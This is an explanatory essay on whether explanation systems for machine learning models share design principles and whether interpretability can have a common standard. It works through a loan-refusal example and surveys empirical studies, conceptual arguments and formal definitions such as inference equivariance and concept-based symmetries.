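# Common design principles for explanation systems, and whether interpretability has a shared standard

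## What an explanation system is, and three meanings of a shared standard

An explanation system is software that gives people reasons for what a machine learning model does. The model is a program that has learned from past examples to turn inputs, such as the details on a loan application, into an output, such as an approval or a refusal. Such models inform decisions about credit, medical treatment and bail, and many are too complicated for anyone to follow step by step. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. "Explainability" usually means the same thing, although some writers distinguish them.

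Developers have many ways to produce explanations and little guidance on choosing among them. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Of these, 53% said they had picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47% because it was popular, and only 29% because rigorous research supported it. The sample is small, but the results are consistent with a lack of guidance. A design principle, a general rule for building explanation systems that holds beyond the case it came from, would give developers a better basis for choosing. It is unsettled whether such principles exist, and whether interpretability has, or could have, one shared standard.

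### One refused loan, explained three ways

Suppose a bank's model turns down a customer who earns £30,000 a year, owes £12,000 to other lenders and has never missed a payment. The bank could explain the refusal with a decision set, a collection of separate if-then rules:

- If income is below £45,000 and other debts exceed £10,000, refuse.
- If the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, refuse.
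- In every other case, approve.

The top rule applies, so the answer is no. A reader can also run the next applicant through the same three lines and predict the outcome. This property is called simulatability, meaning how well a person can work out the model's output by following its logic. Lipton's test in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) is whether someone could take the input and the model's parameters and get through every calculation in a reasonable time. In Lipton's view, a very long rule list or a very deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Size is also ambiguous, since a tree with thousands of branches may need only a dozen steps for any one applicant.

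Now suppose the model is a large neural network that gives each application a score from 0 to 1, and the bank lends at 0.50 or above. Our customer gets 0.20. A feature attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to that output, starting from a baseline, here the average applicant's 0.60:

0.60 (baseline) − 0.25 (income) − 0.20 (other debts) + 0.05 (payment record) = 0.20

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper behind the popular attribution method SHAP, formally requires the scores to add up in this way. With all M inputs present, f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + … + φ_M, where f(x) is the model's output for applicant x, φ₀ is the baseline and each other φ is the score of one input. This requirement alone does not determine the scores. Someone still has to decide what the model's output would be with only some of the inputs, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution*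 (2026) points out that this choice has consequences.

The bank could also give a counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer what change in the input would have changed the output. For example, the bank refused the loan because the applicant earned £30,000, and would have offered it at £45,000 (the incomes come from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's 2017 paper, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*). Ideally the change is the smallest one that works, but often several would work. If the network agrees with the rules above, our customer could instead pay the other debts down to £10,000. Wachter and colleagues think that a varied set of counterfactuals will often be more informative than the single closest one, and that the choice should take account of what the person can change. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020)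 notes that the advice holds only if the bank is still using the same model when the customer reapplies.

These explanations can all be correct and still lead a reader to different conclusions. Removing the income penalty from the sum above raises the score only to 0.45, which suggests that a higher salary would not be enough, but the counterfactual shows that it would. Both are correct because an attribution divides responsibility for the score among inputs that act together and does not predict what happens when one of them changes. A loan applicant could hardly be expected to know that. A method's settings can also change the explanation. In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020), a different way of choosing substitute values for the applicants' details changed the reasons given for the same credit refusals. Loan size was no longer a reason, because similar applicants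 had asked for similar sums, and annual income became the main one.

The attribution and the counterfactual are local explanations, because each covers one decision. The decision set as a whole is a global explanation, because it describes what the model does with every applicant. Which kind a person needs depends on what they will use it for. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) works through the example of a lending system whose explanations have several audiences. A loan officer checking a recommendation would look at similar past applicants, a refused applicant would want to know a few factors they could change, and an executive would want a global explanation to judge whether the model's reasons are sound.

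For the executive, Arya and colleagues suggest a simpler model that imitates the bank's complicated one. If the bank decides by the three rules, the model is readable and serves as its own explanation. If it decides by neural network, the rules are a post-hoc explanation, one that a separate method adds afterwards, and they may be wrong about the network. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that they must be wrong somewhere, since an explanation that fully matched the original model would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong about it in the other 10%.

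An explanation can match every output of a model and still misdescribe how the model produced them. If the bank's network ignored income but relied on postcode, which tracks income closely, rules about income might predict nearly every decision and give the wrong reason each time. Rudin makes the same point about a model that forecasts reoffending from age and criminal history. Because race correlates with both, an explanation based on race could mimic the model's predictions without describing what it computes.

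Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they could tell from the highlights whether the model was right, yet the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither user performance nor human judgement can test faithfulness. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because almost any method fails an all-or-nothing test. An explanation can be simulatable without being faithful, such as three simple rules that misdescribe the model, or faithful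 without being simulatable, such as an accurate list of a million calculations.

### Three things a shared standard could be

People who ask for a standard of interpretability may be asking for quite different things.

One meaning is a regularity in how people understand explanations. If extra rules slow down every kind of reader, that fact about people would hold even if researchers never agreed on a definition and no committee wrote it down. A candidate from psychology is the old estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, which Rudin cites as a reason to keep models small.

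A shared standard could also be a single definition or measure, which does not require an underlying regularity. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) starts from assumptions about a chosen user, turns them into formal constraints and measures how far a model violates each one. Different assumptions give a different theory of interpretability, so the procedure could be exact and universal even if the users had nothing in common.

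Finally, the standard could be an agreed document that someone can check a system against. Such a document can be written before the science and measurement are settled. The EU's AI Act and a 2021 standard from the engineering body IEEE already call for transparency or explainability, while *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) repeats the complaint that the field has no definitive, operational definition of the term. Usability has a similar document, ISO 9241-11, which defines the concept but, according to ISO (2018), doesn't describe specific methods for evaluating it.

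Ideally, the document would cite the measure, and the measure would be based on the regularity, but neither link is guaranteed. Evidence for one is not evidence for the others. For example, an experiment on reading times cannot show that a legal requirement is clear enough to enforce.

### Where the question came from

Researchers had been calling their models interpretable for years before many of them asked how to check this. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described the usual approach as "you'll know it when you see it" and called for evidence-based definitions and tests. They define interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. They argue that some systems, such as software that sorts post by postal code, work well enough without it, but that it is needed when people cannot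 write down everything they want from a model. For instance, a bank may want fair lending decisions but be unable to turn fairness into a complete formula. An explanation then lets someone see what the formula left out.

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels:

- **Application-grounded:** real users do the real task. Loan officers would judge actual applications with the explanations in front of them, and the researcher would count the errors they caught. Explanations written by people make an important baseline.
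- **Human-grounded:** lay people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. They might choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation and an input, or say what would have to change for the output to change.
- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part, and a formal proxy such as the number of rules stands in for quality. This is cheap, but it makes most sense after experiments with people have shown that the proxy tracks something they care about.

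Their plan for connecting these levels already includes the idea of common principles. They imagine a large table with a row for each real task, a column for each explanation method, and in each cell a measure of how well the method served the task. Researchers could then use statistical methods to look for a few hidden factors behind the whole table. Seemingly unrelated tasks, such as preventing a medical error at the bedside and spotting abusive posts on social media, might need similar explanations because both involve a quick decision about a single case. Doshi-Velez and Kim list candidate factors for tasks, including time pressure and the user's expertise, and for methods, including the number and form of "cognitive chunks", the basic units of an explanation. If a few such factors explained most of the table, designers could apply lessons from one field to another; otherwise, each application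 would need its own research.

Nobody has filled in that table, and most papers report nothing that would go in it. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a database of 18,254 explainability papers and found that 128, or 0.7%, had tested their methods with people. That figure is probably too low, because they searched titles and abstracts for words like "user" next to "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview", but not next to "study", and so would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found user studies in 11%. The same share gave a formal definition of what an explanation should achieve. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error in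 their search would raise their figure only to 7%, so the two counts are closer than they look.

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues from Harvard and Google reported one of the more careful human-grounded experiments. They found that added complexity in decision sets had similar effects across tasks and domains, and suggested that explanation systems may have common design principles, as user interfaces do.

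### What would count for and against common principles

The best evidence for a principle is a trend that keeps its direction when the conditions change. To test the rule "keep the decision set short", a researcher could lengthen a set of loan rules from three lines to ten and give both versions to loan officers and applicants, asking some to predict the model's output and others to look for its mistakes. The researcher could then present the same logic as a decision tree, and repeat everything with medical recommendations. The size of the effect can vary. If the longer version slows officers by four seconds and applicants by fifteen, the shorter one is still better for both.

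A reversal would be much more damaging to the rule. If the officers caught more mistakes with ten lines while the applicants caught fewer, it would fail as a general rule, at least until somebody worked out under what condition it holds. Finding no effect in one group proves less, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) collects examples of published studies that contradict each other. Some studies found that counterfactuals raised users' trust and made them think longer about a recommendation. Another found no such benefit, and its researchers suspected that counterfactuals only added mental work. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that the contradictions come from poorly described differences in the users' expertise and in their tasks. This is a plausible hypothesis,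 but the studies also used different systems and settings, so we can't tell which difference caused two of them to disagree. An experiment that changes only the users, or only the task, would be better evidence than many conflicting papers.

*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2022) lists developers, managers, decision-makers, affected people and regulators as groups with their own reasons for wanting explanations, and concludes that no single technique suits them all. This seems right, but it concerns what to explain, and differences of that kind are not reversals either. A loan officer and an applicant could need different facts and still both struggle with a rule that depends on five newly defined terms.

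A principle can also survive contrary results because it is too vague to be proven wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche complain that many guidelines offer advice like "consider user goals" without specifying which features a designer should change, or how. A principle can still be useful if it applies only under certain conditions, but those conditions have to be stated before the results come in. ISO's 1998 definition of usability, which Userfocus reproduces, refers to "specified users" with "specified goals", and interface designers have been able to work with it.

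Trends also have to hold outside the laboratory. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, the forerunner of the 2019 experiment, Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018) distinguish two kinds of task. Checking that an output follows from the rules requires only the explanation, while noticing that the model is about to make a mistake also requires facts about the world. They studied the first kind because it is easier to control, but say that the second is "ultimately what we care about". A rule that speeds up every reader in experiments of the first kind could therefore still fail to stop a bank's loan officers from approving the wrong loans.

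## Conceptual arguments for and against a single standard

Researchers were arguing about a single standard of interpretability before they had many experiments to draw on. Argument alone cannot show that a design rule works, but it can narrow down what kind of standard is possible. Several of the best-known arguments support a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from them.

### What people have in common

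The simplest argument for a standard is that everyone has limited memory and attention. An explanation is useless to a reader who can't keep track of it, so some limits should apply to explanations for every audience. These premises are hard to dispute, but the limits they support are very loose. Lipton accepts that human cognition restricts what could count as a "reasonable" time for working through a model, but only to within several orders of magnitude. If the strictest reader allowed one minute, a range of three orders of magnitude would extend to almost 17 hours. That would rule out a model with a million calculations, which would take more than eleven days at one per second, but it wouldn't help a bank decide whether its decision set should have three lines or thirty.

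A defender could reply that "keep it short" needs no exact limit, but only experiments can support that claim, because it concerns what happens below the limit.

A richer argument is that people also share habits of explanation. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and drew out three common features:

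- **Contrastive:** people ask why one thing happened rather than another. A customer who asks why the bank refused the loan may mean "rather than approving it" or "rather than offering me a smaller one", and the answers differ.
- **Selective:** people expect one or two causes, not the complete list.
- **Social:** people fit an explanation to what they think the listener already believes.

If people explain things to each other in this way and expect the same of machines, every explanation system should have these features. Miller bases the second premise on de Graaf and Malle's argument that people assign human-like traits to artificial agents. The features are already used outside credit models. For example, *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies all three to systems that explain a robot's plans.

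One of the experiments behind the social feature shows that explanations can follow a shared principle and still differ. In this experiment, described by Miller, Slugoski and colleagues gave participants a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. Each participant then explained the assault to a partner who supposedly knew about George, about the circumstances of the fight, or about neither. Participants all followed one rule, roughly "leave out what the listener already knows", so their explanations of the same event differed depending on what they thought the partner knew.

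Miller also cites a study of irrelevant detail, in which Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades after telling them that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Adding irrelevant facts about him made the predictions less extreme in both cases. In a follow-up, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the facts were a random selection. This suggests that the facts had affected predictions because people assumed someone had a reason for mentioning them, not because they had run out of memory. A feature attribution that lists twenty inputs might similarly lead a loan officer to underrate the two that mattered, and a note saying that the list includes every input might help. This is a guess, since the experiments did not test explanations of models.

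The argument from shared habits has gaps. Miller concentrates on "everyday" explanations of particular events, so his work has less to offer an executive who wants a global explanation. Philosophers also disagree about contrast. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites Ruben, who doubts that causal explanations are always contrastive and thinks that older theories could account for them if they were. I expect this disagreement to matter less to designers than to philosophers, because a contrastive question, which requires only the difference between two cases, is often easier to answer anyway.

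A more serious gap is that people's natural habits don't always serve them well. Miller notes that biases affect which causes people select, and suggests that a system meant to build trust could give simplicity as much weight as likelihood, or more. That would be a poor design for a loan officer whose job is to catch the model's mistakes. *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning* (Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2021) concludes that social science findings are necessary but not sufficient, and that researchers must also test whether an explanation helps its audience achieve its goals.

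### General rules and the problem of vagueness

Lage and colleagues compare explanation systems with user interfaces, which serve very different people and tasks but still have general design rules, such as letting users undo a mistake. By analogy, explanation systems probably have general rules too, since people also read explanations and act on them. One weakness in the analogy is that designers of explanations get less of the feedback that would correct a bad rule. A user who can't find the undo button knows that something is wrong, but a reader who misunderstands an explanation, or believes an unfaithful one, may never find out.

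Conversation may be a closer comparison. Miller draws on Hilton, who argued that explanations should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. These call for saying what is true and supported by evidence, giving as much information as the exchange requires and no more, and being relevant, clear, brief and orderly. If an activity as varied as conversation has general rules, explanation could have them too. But Grice's rules don't specify how much information is "required", and they can conflict, since a complete account of a neural network's calculations will not be brief.

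Critics of a single standard can object that a rule for every audience and task must leave out the specifics designers need, and so cannot guide anyone. Laub, Pho and Wong (2025), in *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, report a similar complaint that Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition is subjective and "broad-brush". For example, people understand well how neural networks operate in general but still regard a particular trained network as a black box. *In Terms of Explainability* has the same problem. One of its requirements for explainable systems is that any representative of the target group must be able to interpret the content, which does little more than restate the aim.

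But the objection's first premise is too strong. A rule can take account of the audience without being vague. "Leave out what the reader already knows" is definite once the bank knows who the reader is. Other rules are specific from the start. "When refusing someone, state a change that would have reversed the decision" could apply to lending, hiring and insurance, and a designer can see at once whether an explanation breaks it. To check "be understandable", the designer would first have to choose a test. The objection therefore applies to much published advice, but not to general principles as such.

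### Whether there is one thing to measure

Another argument for a standard is that researchers often describe one model as more interpretable than another, which makes sense only if both are judged by the same measure. Lipton complained in 2016 that papers were making these claims without defining interpretability, which gave them a "quasi-scientific character". Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, still call the field "ill-posed", because existing definitions provide neither a formal test of interpretability nor principles for designing interpretable models.

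The complaint is fair, but needing a measure doesn't prove that a suitable one exists. Comparing models also doesn't require a single standard. Researchers could use several measures without combining them into one score, as car buyers do with fuel consumption and boot space, provided they say which measure they are using. Lipton proposes a similar remedy, that anyone who calls a model interpretable should fix a specific definition and show that the model meets it. Even the mathematical definition that Barbiero and colleagues propose depends on the user, so the same model could be interpretable to an engineer but not to a customer.

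Lipton argues that "interpretability" refers to several properties, so there is no single one to measure. People want interpretability for different reasons: to trust a model, to learn about causes, to know whether the model will work in new conditions, to get useful information, or to check that its decisions are fair. A property that serves one of these aims may not serve another.

A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, which Lipton takes from Caruana and colleagues, illustrates the difference. The model had learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk, which was true in the data because hospitals treated those patients more aggressively. A developer could learn from a faithful explanation that the model was unsafe for deciding whom to treat first. A reader looking for causes might conclude from the same explanation that asthma protects people from pneumonia.

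Different aims alone do not prove that there are different properties, since one property can serve many aims. Lipton's better evidence is that the properties can conflict. Linear models, which add up weighted inputs, have well-understood training procedures. But to match a neural network's accuracy, they often need heavily processed inputs that mean little to a reader, while the network can use nearly raw data. The linear model is then more interpretable in how it is trained but less interpretable in what its inputs mean.

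This is a strong argument against ranking all models on one scale, but a much weaker one against common principles for presenting explanations, since readers who need different facts may still struggle with the same things.

### Different goals, and doing without the concept

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*, base their case on people's goals. They argue that understanding a system has value only if it helps someone achieve something. Different groups are trying to achieve different things and need different kinds of information, so there cannot be just one kind of intelligibility, their umbrella term for interpretability and explainability. They describe three groups, which translate easily to the bank:

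| Group | At the bank | What they need to know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People affected by the system | Loan applicant | Which changes in the inputs would change the output |
| Users | Loan officer | What the system is meant to do, and when it works |
| Engineers | Developer | How the system computes its outputs |

Their example of the first kind of knowledge is a system that computes x² − y². One program might square both numbers and subtract, while another multiplies (x + y) by (x − y). An engineer who wants to change the program needs to know which one is running, but someone who only supplies the inputs doesn't.

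Zhou and Danks reject a single notion with "free parameters" such as the reader's background knowledge, because they think the groups' needs differ in kind. But they also say that moving from affected people to users to engineers largely means providing more and more information. If so, the needs may differ more in amount than their main argument suggests. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) similarly describes the concerns of different communities as broadly compatible, though not identical. The engineer's version would still be too detailed for the bank's applicant, but common rules could govern how to cut it down.

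On Zhou and Danks's view, false statements can make a system more intelligible. A simplification may be slightly wrong only about conditions that the user never meets, and may help them use the system correctly everywhere else. *In Terms of Explainability* disagrees, and includes "provably correct" in its final definition of an explanation. The two papers are therefore split on whether explanations should always be true, which looks like the safest candidate for a universal rule. In practice the gap is smaller, because Zhou and Danks still recommend truth as the default. A user's conditions can change, as when a loan officer moves to a new kind of loan and meets the cases that the simplification got wrong.

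In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questions whether anyone needs the concept. Krishnan argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people who ask for interpretability often want something else, such as justified decisions or an absence of discrimination. They can sometimes get those things without interpreting the algorithm, so researchers who concentrate on interpretability may overlook other solutions. For instance, a bank could look for discrimination by comparing its refusal rates for equally creditworthy applicants from different groups, without explaining any individual decision.

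Krishnan also distinguishes the causes of an output from its justification. The paper draws a comparison with someone who, when asked for the reasons behind an answer, describes "how their neurons are firing" (quoted in Pedeferri, 2021). A perfectly faithful account of a neural network could be just as unhelpful to a customer who wants to know whether the refusal was justified.

Some goals do seem to require an explanation. The comparison of refusal rates would not tell our customer what to change or how to contest the decision. The asthma case is an even stronger objection to Krishnan's view, because testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern. According to Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, the researchers noticed the problem because they could read the rules of a simple model, and might otherwise have missed it. Krishnan does not claim to have shown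 decisively that the concept should be abandoned, and these examples do not refute the more modest conclusion that a standard should start from what people are trying to achieve. Grote argues similarly in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity in medicine is a problem if it stops a model from working reliably on new patients or stops doctors from making good decisions with it.

### Positions in between

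If audiences and goals matter, a standard could fix the form of a claim and leave blanks for them. Under the definition in *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019), a system is explainable only with respect to a particular matter and a particular group. *In Terms of Explainability* compares four definitions of this type and combines them into a longer form. For the refused loan, the bank might fill it in as follows:

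- **Explaining system:** the bank's app
- **Matter to explain:** the credit model's refusal
- **Target group:** refused applicants
- **Context:** at home, after the decision
- **Goal:** knowing what to change before reapplying

This partly answers Zhou and Danks, since the goal is one of the blanks. It would also let a regulator see whether two banks were claiming the same thing. But the form does not specify what a good explanation contains. The final version requires information that "measurably contributes" to understanding, and someone still has to choose the measure. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* predicts that each field will eventually work out what has to be explainable to whom, after which "explainable" alone could refer to a clear standard within that field.

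Laub and colleagues propose something like this for industries. Experts in each one would write a list of requirements, and a model would count as interpretable only if it met them all. Their own list, for insurance pricing, includes an exact description of how each factor affects the price, a clear account of how factors interact, a ranking of the factors by importance, and the exclusion of unimportant ones. They build such requirements into the structure of the model or add penalties during training, which then minimises

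average prediction error + ω₁P₁ + … + ω_zP_z

where each P is the penalty for violating one requirement and each ω sets how heavily that penalty counts against accuracy.

A pass-or-fail list would settle many arguments about whether a model qualifies, but it would not guarantee that anyone understood the model. Laub and colleagues chose their requirements by examining the literature and the traditional pricing models that the industry already considers interpretable, so the list may partly describe what actuaries are used to. Customers and regulators, who also have an interest in insurance prices, may need something else. Hardly anything in the four requirements above is specific to insurance, and a bank could adopt them almost unchanged. This suggests that standards for different industries might share most of their requirements.

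Another option is to sort applications by the type of explanation they need. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (Sheh and Monteath, 2018; copy posted online in 2026) uses three dimensions. Source is whether the explanation is post-hoc or comes from the decision process itself. Depth is whether it covers only how the model used the inputs or also how training produced the model. Scope is whether it justifies particular decisions or teaches the reader how the system behaves in general.

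Sheh and Monteath think a plausible rationalisation is enough when a service robot takes an unexpected route, and that one the user will accept may even be better than the true reason. They require the true reason for accident investigations and legal compliance. A bank might have both a friendly chatbot and a compliance department, so these categories are more useful than an industry label for deciding what to build. However, Sheh and Monteath based the assignments on their own judgement about a few examples, and they leave developing metrics to future work.

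### A definition based on form

All these compromises make interpretability depend on the people or the field involved. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) instead treats it as primarily a matter of a model's form, independent of data and domain knowledge. Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable under this definition whether the gravitational constant has its real value or equals 1. The paper reserves "explainability" for connecting a model to what scientists already know about the world. It also compares interpretability to description length, roughly how briefly the model can be specified. If that comparison held exactly, a single scale for every field would look much more achievable.

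But the same review calls interpretability subjective and lets the designer or user decide what they can interpret. A definition that doesn't depend on the subject matter can therefore still depend on the reader. Gambhir and colleagues also count access and documentation as part of interpretability, so even a simple model is not interpretable to outsiders if a company keeps it secret.

Another problem with description length is that it depends on which operations count as a single step, and someone has to choose those operations with a reader in mind. In an example from Sheh and Monteath, "Refuse anyone whose debts exceed their income" is a short rule, but a decision tree that can only compare one input at a time with a fixed number has to approximate it with a long series of if-then rules. Sheh and Monteath consider that series no more informative to a person than a neural network's weights.

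A standard based on form alone also leaves out what the inputs mean. Suppose the bank replaced "income" and "other debts" in its three rules with "x₁" and "x₂". The structure would be identical, and a physicist could still trace every step, but the customer would no longer know why the bank had refused the loan. Both versions would score the same under this standard.

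## Mathematical definitions and impossibility results

Some researchers have tried to use mathematics to settle whether interpretability has a single standard. A formal definition would let anyone check whether a model counts as interpretable, and a theorem can permanently rule out a kind of explanation, which no experiment can do. So far, the definitions are general only because they leave the user unspecified, and the theorems cover fewer cases than their names suggest.

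### Two routes to the same answer

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, start from an idea close to simulatability, that users can correctly predict an interpretable model's results. They add an explicit translation between the model's terms and the user's. Let m be the model, h the user's own reasoning and τ the translation. The model is interpretable to that user, through that translation, if for every input x

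τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x))

On the left, someone runs the model and translates its answer. On the right, someone translates the input and the user works out the answer unaided. As a diagram:

```
model's input  ——— m ———>  model's output
      |                          |
      τ                          τ
      v                          v
user's input   ——— h ———>  user's output
```

The definition requires both routes from top left to bottom right to end in the same place. Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance.

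Suppose a customer thinks in terms of "low income" and "high debts", and expects a refusal when both apply. The translation counts income below £45,000 as low and other debts above £10,000 as high. For applicants who have never missed a payment, the bank's model gives:

| Income | Other debts | Run the model | Translate the input | Customer's prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £30,000 | £12,000 | Refuse | Low income, high debts | Refuse |
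| £42,000 | £12,000 | Refuse | Low income, high debts | Refuse |
| £50,000 | £12,000 | Approve | Income not low, high debts | Approve |

The routes agree in every row. But if the customer assumes that "low" means below £40,000, they won't count the applicant on £42,000 as having a low income, and will wrongly predict an approval. Only the translation has changed; the model and the reasoning are the same. So even a very simple model could fail to meet this definition if the bank didn't disclose its thresholds.

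If the routes agree for some inputs and not others, the model is partially interpretable. Post-hoc explanations have to pass the test twice, first between the original model and its simpler imitation, then between the imitation and the user. If the imitation matches the bank's network on 90% of applications, and an executive can predict the imitation's output on 90%, the executive is guaranteed to be right about the network on only 80%.

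The definition is so general that it excludes no model by itself. If the "user" reasons exactly as the model does and the translation changes nothing, the two routes are identical for any model. Barbiero and colleagues accept that every function is interpretable in principle, but add that not every user will find it easy to understand. In practice, an auditor would have to fix the user and the translation before the test, because otherwise a bank could choose a pair that makes its model look interpretable.

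### Why checking every case is hopeless

The equation has to hold for every possible input, and the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with the number of features. D yes-or-no features have 2^D combinations, so there are 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, possible 10 by 10 images of black or white pixels. That is far fewer than the number of atoms in the observable universe, usually estimated at around 10⁸⁰, although Barbiero and colleagues say it is more. The mistake doesn't affect their argument, because checking a billion images a second would still take about 40 trillion years.

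They propose checking a small set of concepts instead, provided those concepts keep all the information in the input that affects the output. If a bank holds 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, the full table has 1,048,576 rows, but eight rows are enough if three yes-or-no concepts determine every decision. Their theorem is that this shortcut exists exactly when such concepts exist and the translation is sound, meaning that a translated word applies to the same objects as the original. For example, "rubrum" is a sound Latin translation of "red", but "unum" ("one") is not.

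The proof is short and leaves two gaps. First, "exactly when" holds only for someone who checks row by row. Knowing a model's structure can shorten the checking in other ways. For example, two straight lines that agree at two points agree everywhere. Second, the theorem assumes a sound translation. With images, establishing one takes most of the effort, because somebody has to show that the model's "red" matches the user's in every picture. This is easier with a loan form, where income is already a labelled number.

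A person can also predict decisions correctly while confusing the concepts behind them. The bank refuses people who have both a low income and high debts, so a customer who swapped the two labels would still predict every decision. But an applicant with a low income and modest debts, whom the bank would approve, would then believe that their income is fine and their debts are already high. They might borrow more, assuming it makes no difference, and lose the loan. Barbiero and colleagues give a similar example with the Latin words for zero and one, and conclude that someone must align the concepts separately.

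### From one condition to four, then three

In *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, Barbiero and colleagues therefore treat the ability to predict outputs as essential but not sufficient. They keep inference equivariance and add three further conditions. They call all four "symmetries", the mathematical term for properties that stay the same under some transformation. The three additions lead to design rules:

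| Symmetry | Design rule | What it disqualifies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information invariance | Keep only the information the output needs | Feature attributions over raw inputs |
| Concept-closure invariance | Use concepts that mean the same to the model and the user | Decision trees that split on single pixels |
| Structural invariance | Use a form of model that the user can reason about | Unrestricted neural networks between the concepts and the output |

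A concept bottleneck model, for example, first predicts concepts that people have named and then computes its output from those concepts alone. It satisfies the concept rule by design, but it fails the structural rule if the second step uses a neural network.

The user's limited capacity enters through structural invariance. Stripped of its probabilities, the paper's example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A bank might use such a model to flag applications where the form and the credit file disagree about whether the applicant has a job. One user is a student who can reason only with weighted sums. Any weighted sum f has f(0,0) + f(1,1) = f(0,1) + f(1,0), but here the left side is 0 and the right side is 2, so the student can never reproduce the model. A researcher who can also handle functions with a kink could write

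x₁ + x₂ − 2 × max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

and get all four cases right. The same model is interpretable to the researcher and not to the student.

However, the student would easily understand the word "disagree". Once that is a single concept, the rule is to flag the application if the records disagree, which a weighted sum can express. A richer vocabulary can therefore make up for a weaker ability to combine concepts. The paper takes the user's reasoning ability as given, so it does not address when a new concept is worth learning.

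*The Standard Interpretable Model* rebuilds the theory around what Barbiero and colleagues call a bounded formal user. This user has a fixed vocabulary, a way to judge how far each word applies to an object, and limited time or computing power. Three premises say what such a user needs:

- **Concept alignment:** the model must use each concept as the user does. If a loan officer judges one applicant's income more stable than another's, the model's score for "stable income" must put them in the same order. The size of the gap doesn't matter.
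- **Dependence on concepts:** a change that leaves every shared concept alone must leave the output alone. If postcode isn't among the concepts and affects none of them, changing it can't change the decision.
- **A tractable form:** the output must depend on the concepts in a way that the user can work through.

Each premise becomes an equation. For a user who can handle only straight-line relationships, the third is

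f(c) = ½ [f(c + δ) + f(c − δ)]

where c is a concept's value and δ is any step up or down. At c = 3 with a step of 1, the function 2c passes, because the average of 8 and 4 is 6. The function c² fails, because the average of 16 and 4 is 10 rather than 9.

Developers can penalize violations of the equations during training, much as Laub and colleagues do for insurance pricing, or build the conditions into the model's structure. In the paper's experiments, penalties enforced the conditions only approximately and only on data like the training data. Conditions built into the structure also held on unfamiliar data.

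Measuring the violations can also reveal faults in models. Barbiero and colleagues showed pairs of images to two models that handle pictures and text, and asked which image was redder. Some answers changed when the images swapped places. They also asked the language model Qwen2.5 for predictions with written reasoning, and measured how much the predictions depended on that reasoning. The scores were above 0.8 on a scale from 0 (complete dependence) to 1 (no dependence). Steerling-8B, a language model built around labelled concepts, did much better. About 500 of its 33,000 human-supervised concepts accounted for nearly all of its predictions. But 500 is too many for a person to inspect, and restricting the model to 16 made its predictions worse.

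The paper's boldest claim is that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design, but its evidence is less clear-cut. A small language model that chose words from concepts alone had more than ten times the perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) of an ordinary model. Adding a second component that could use other information closed most of the gap, but users can't follow what that component does. They can switch it off to get a readable model, which is useful, but perplexity then returns to about its earlier level.

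Within a year, the theory went from one condition to four and then to three. *The Standard Interpretable Model* lists as an open question whether its premises cover everything that matters, so they are best treated as a proposal.

### Murphy's objection and the reply

Kevin Murphy wrote in a 2023 machine learning textbook that "there is no universal, mathematical definition of interpretability, and there never will be". Barbiero and colleagues say the usual reason for this view is that interpretability depends on the user and the task. They reply that the view describes the current state of the field, not a permanent limit. Three of their four symmetries include a user, so their definition can allow for differences between people and still be mathematically general.

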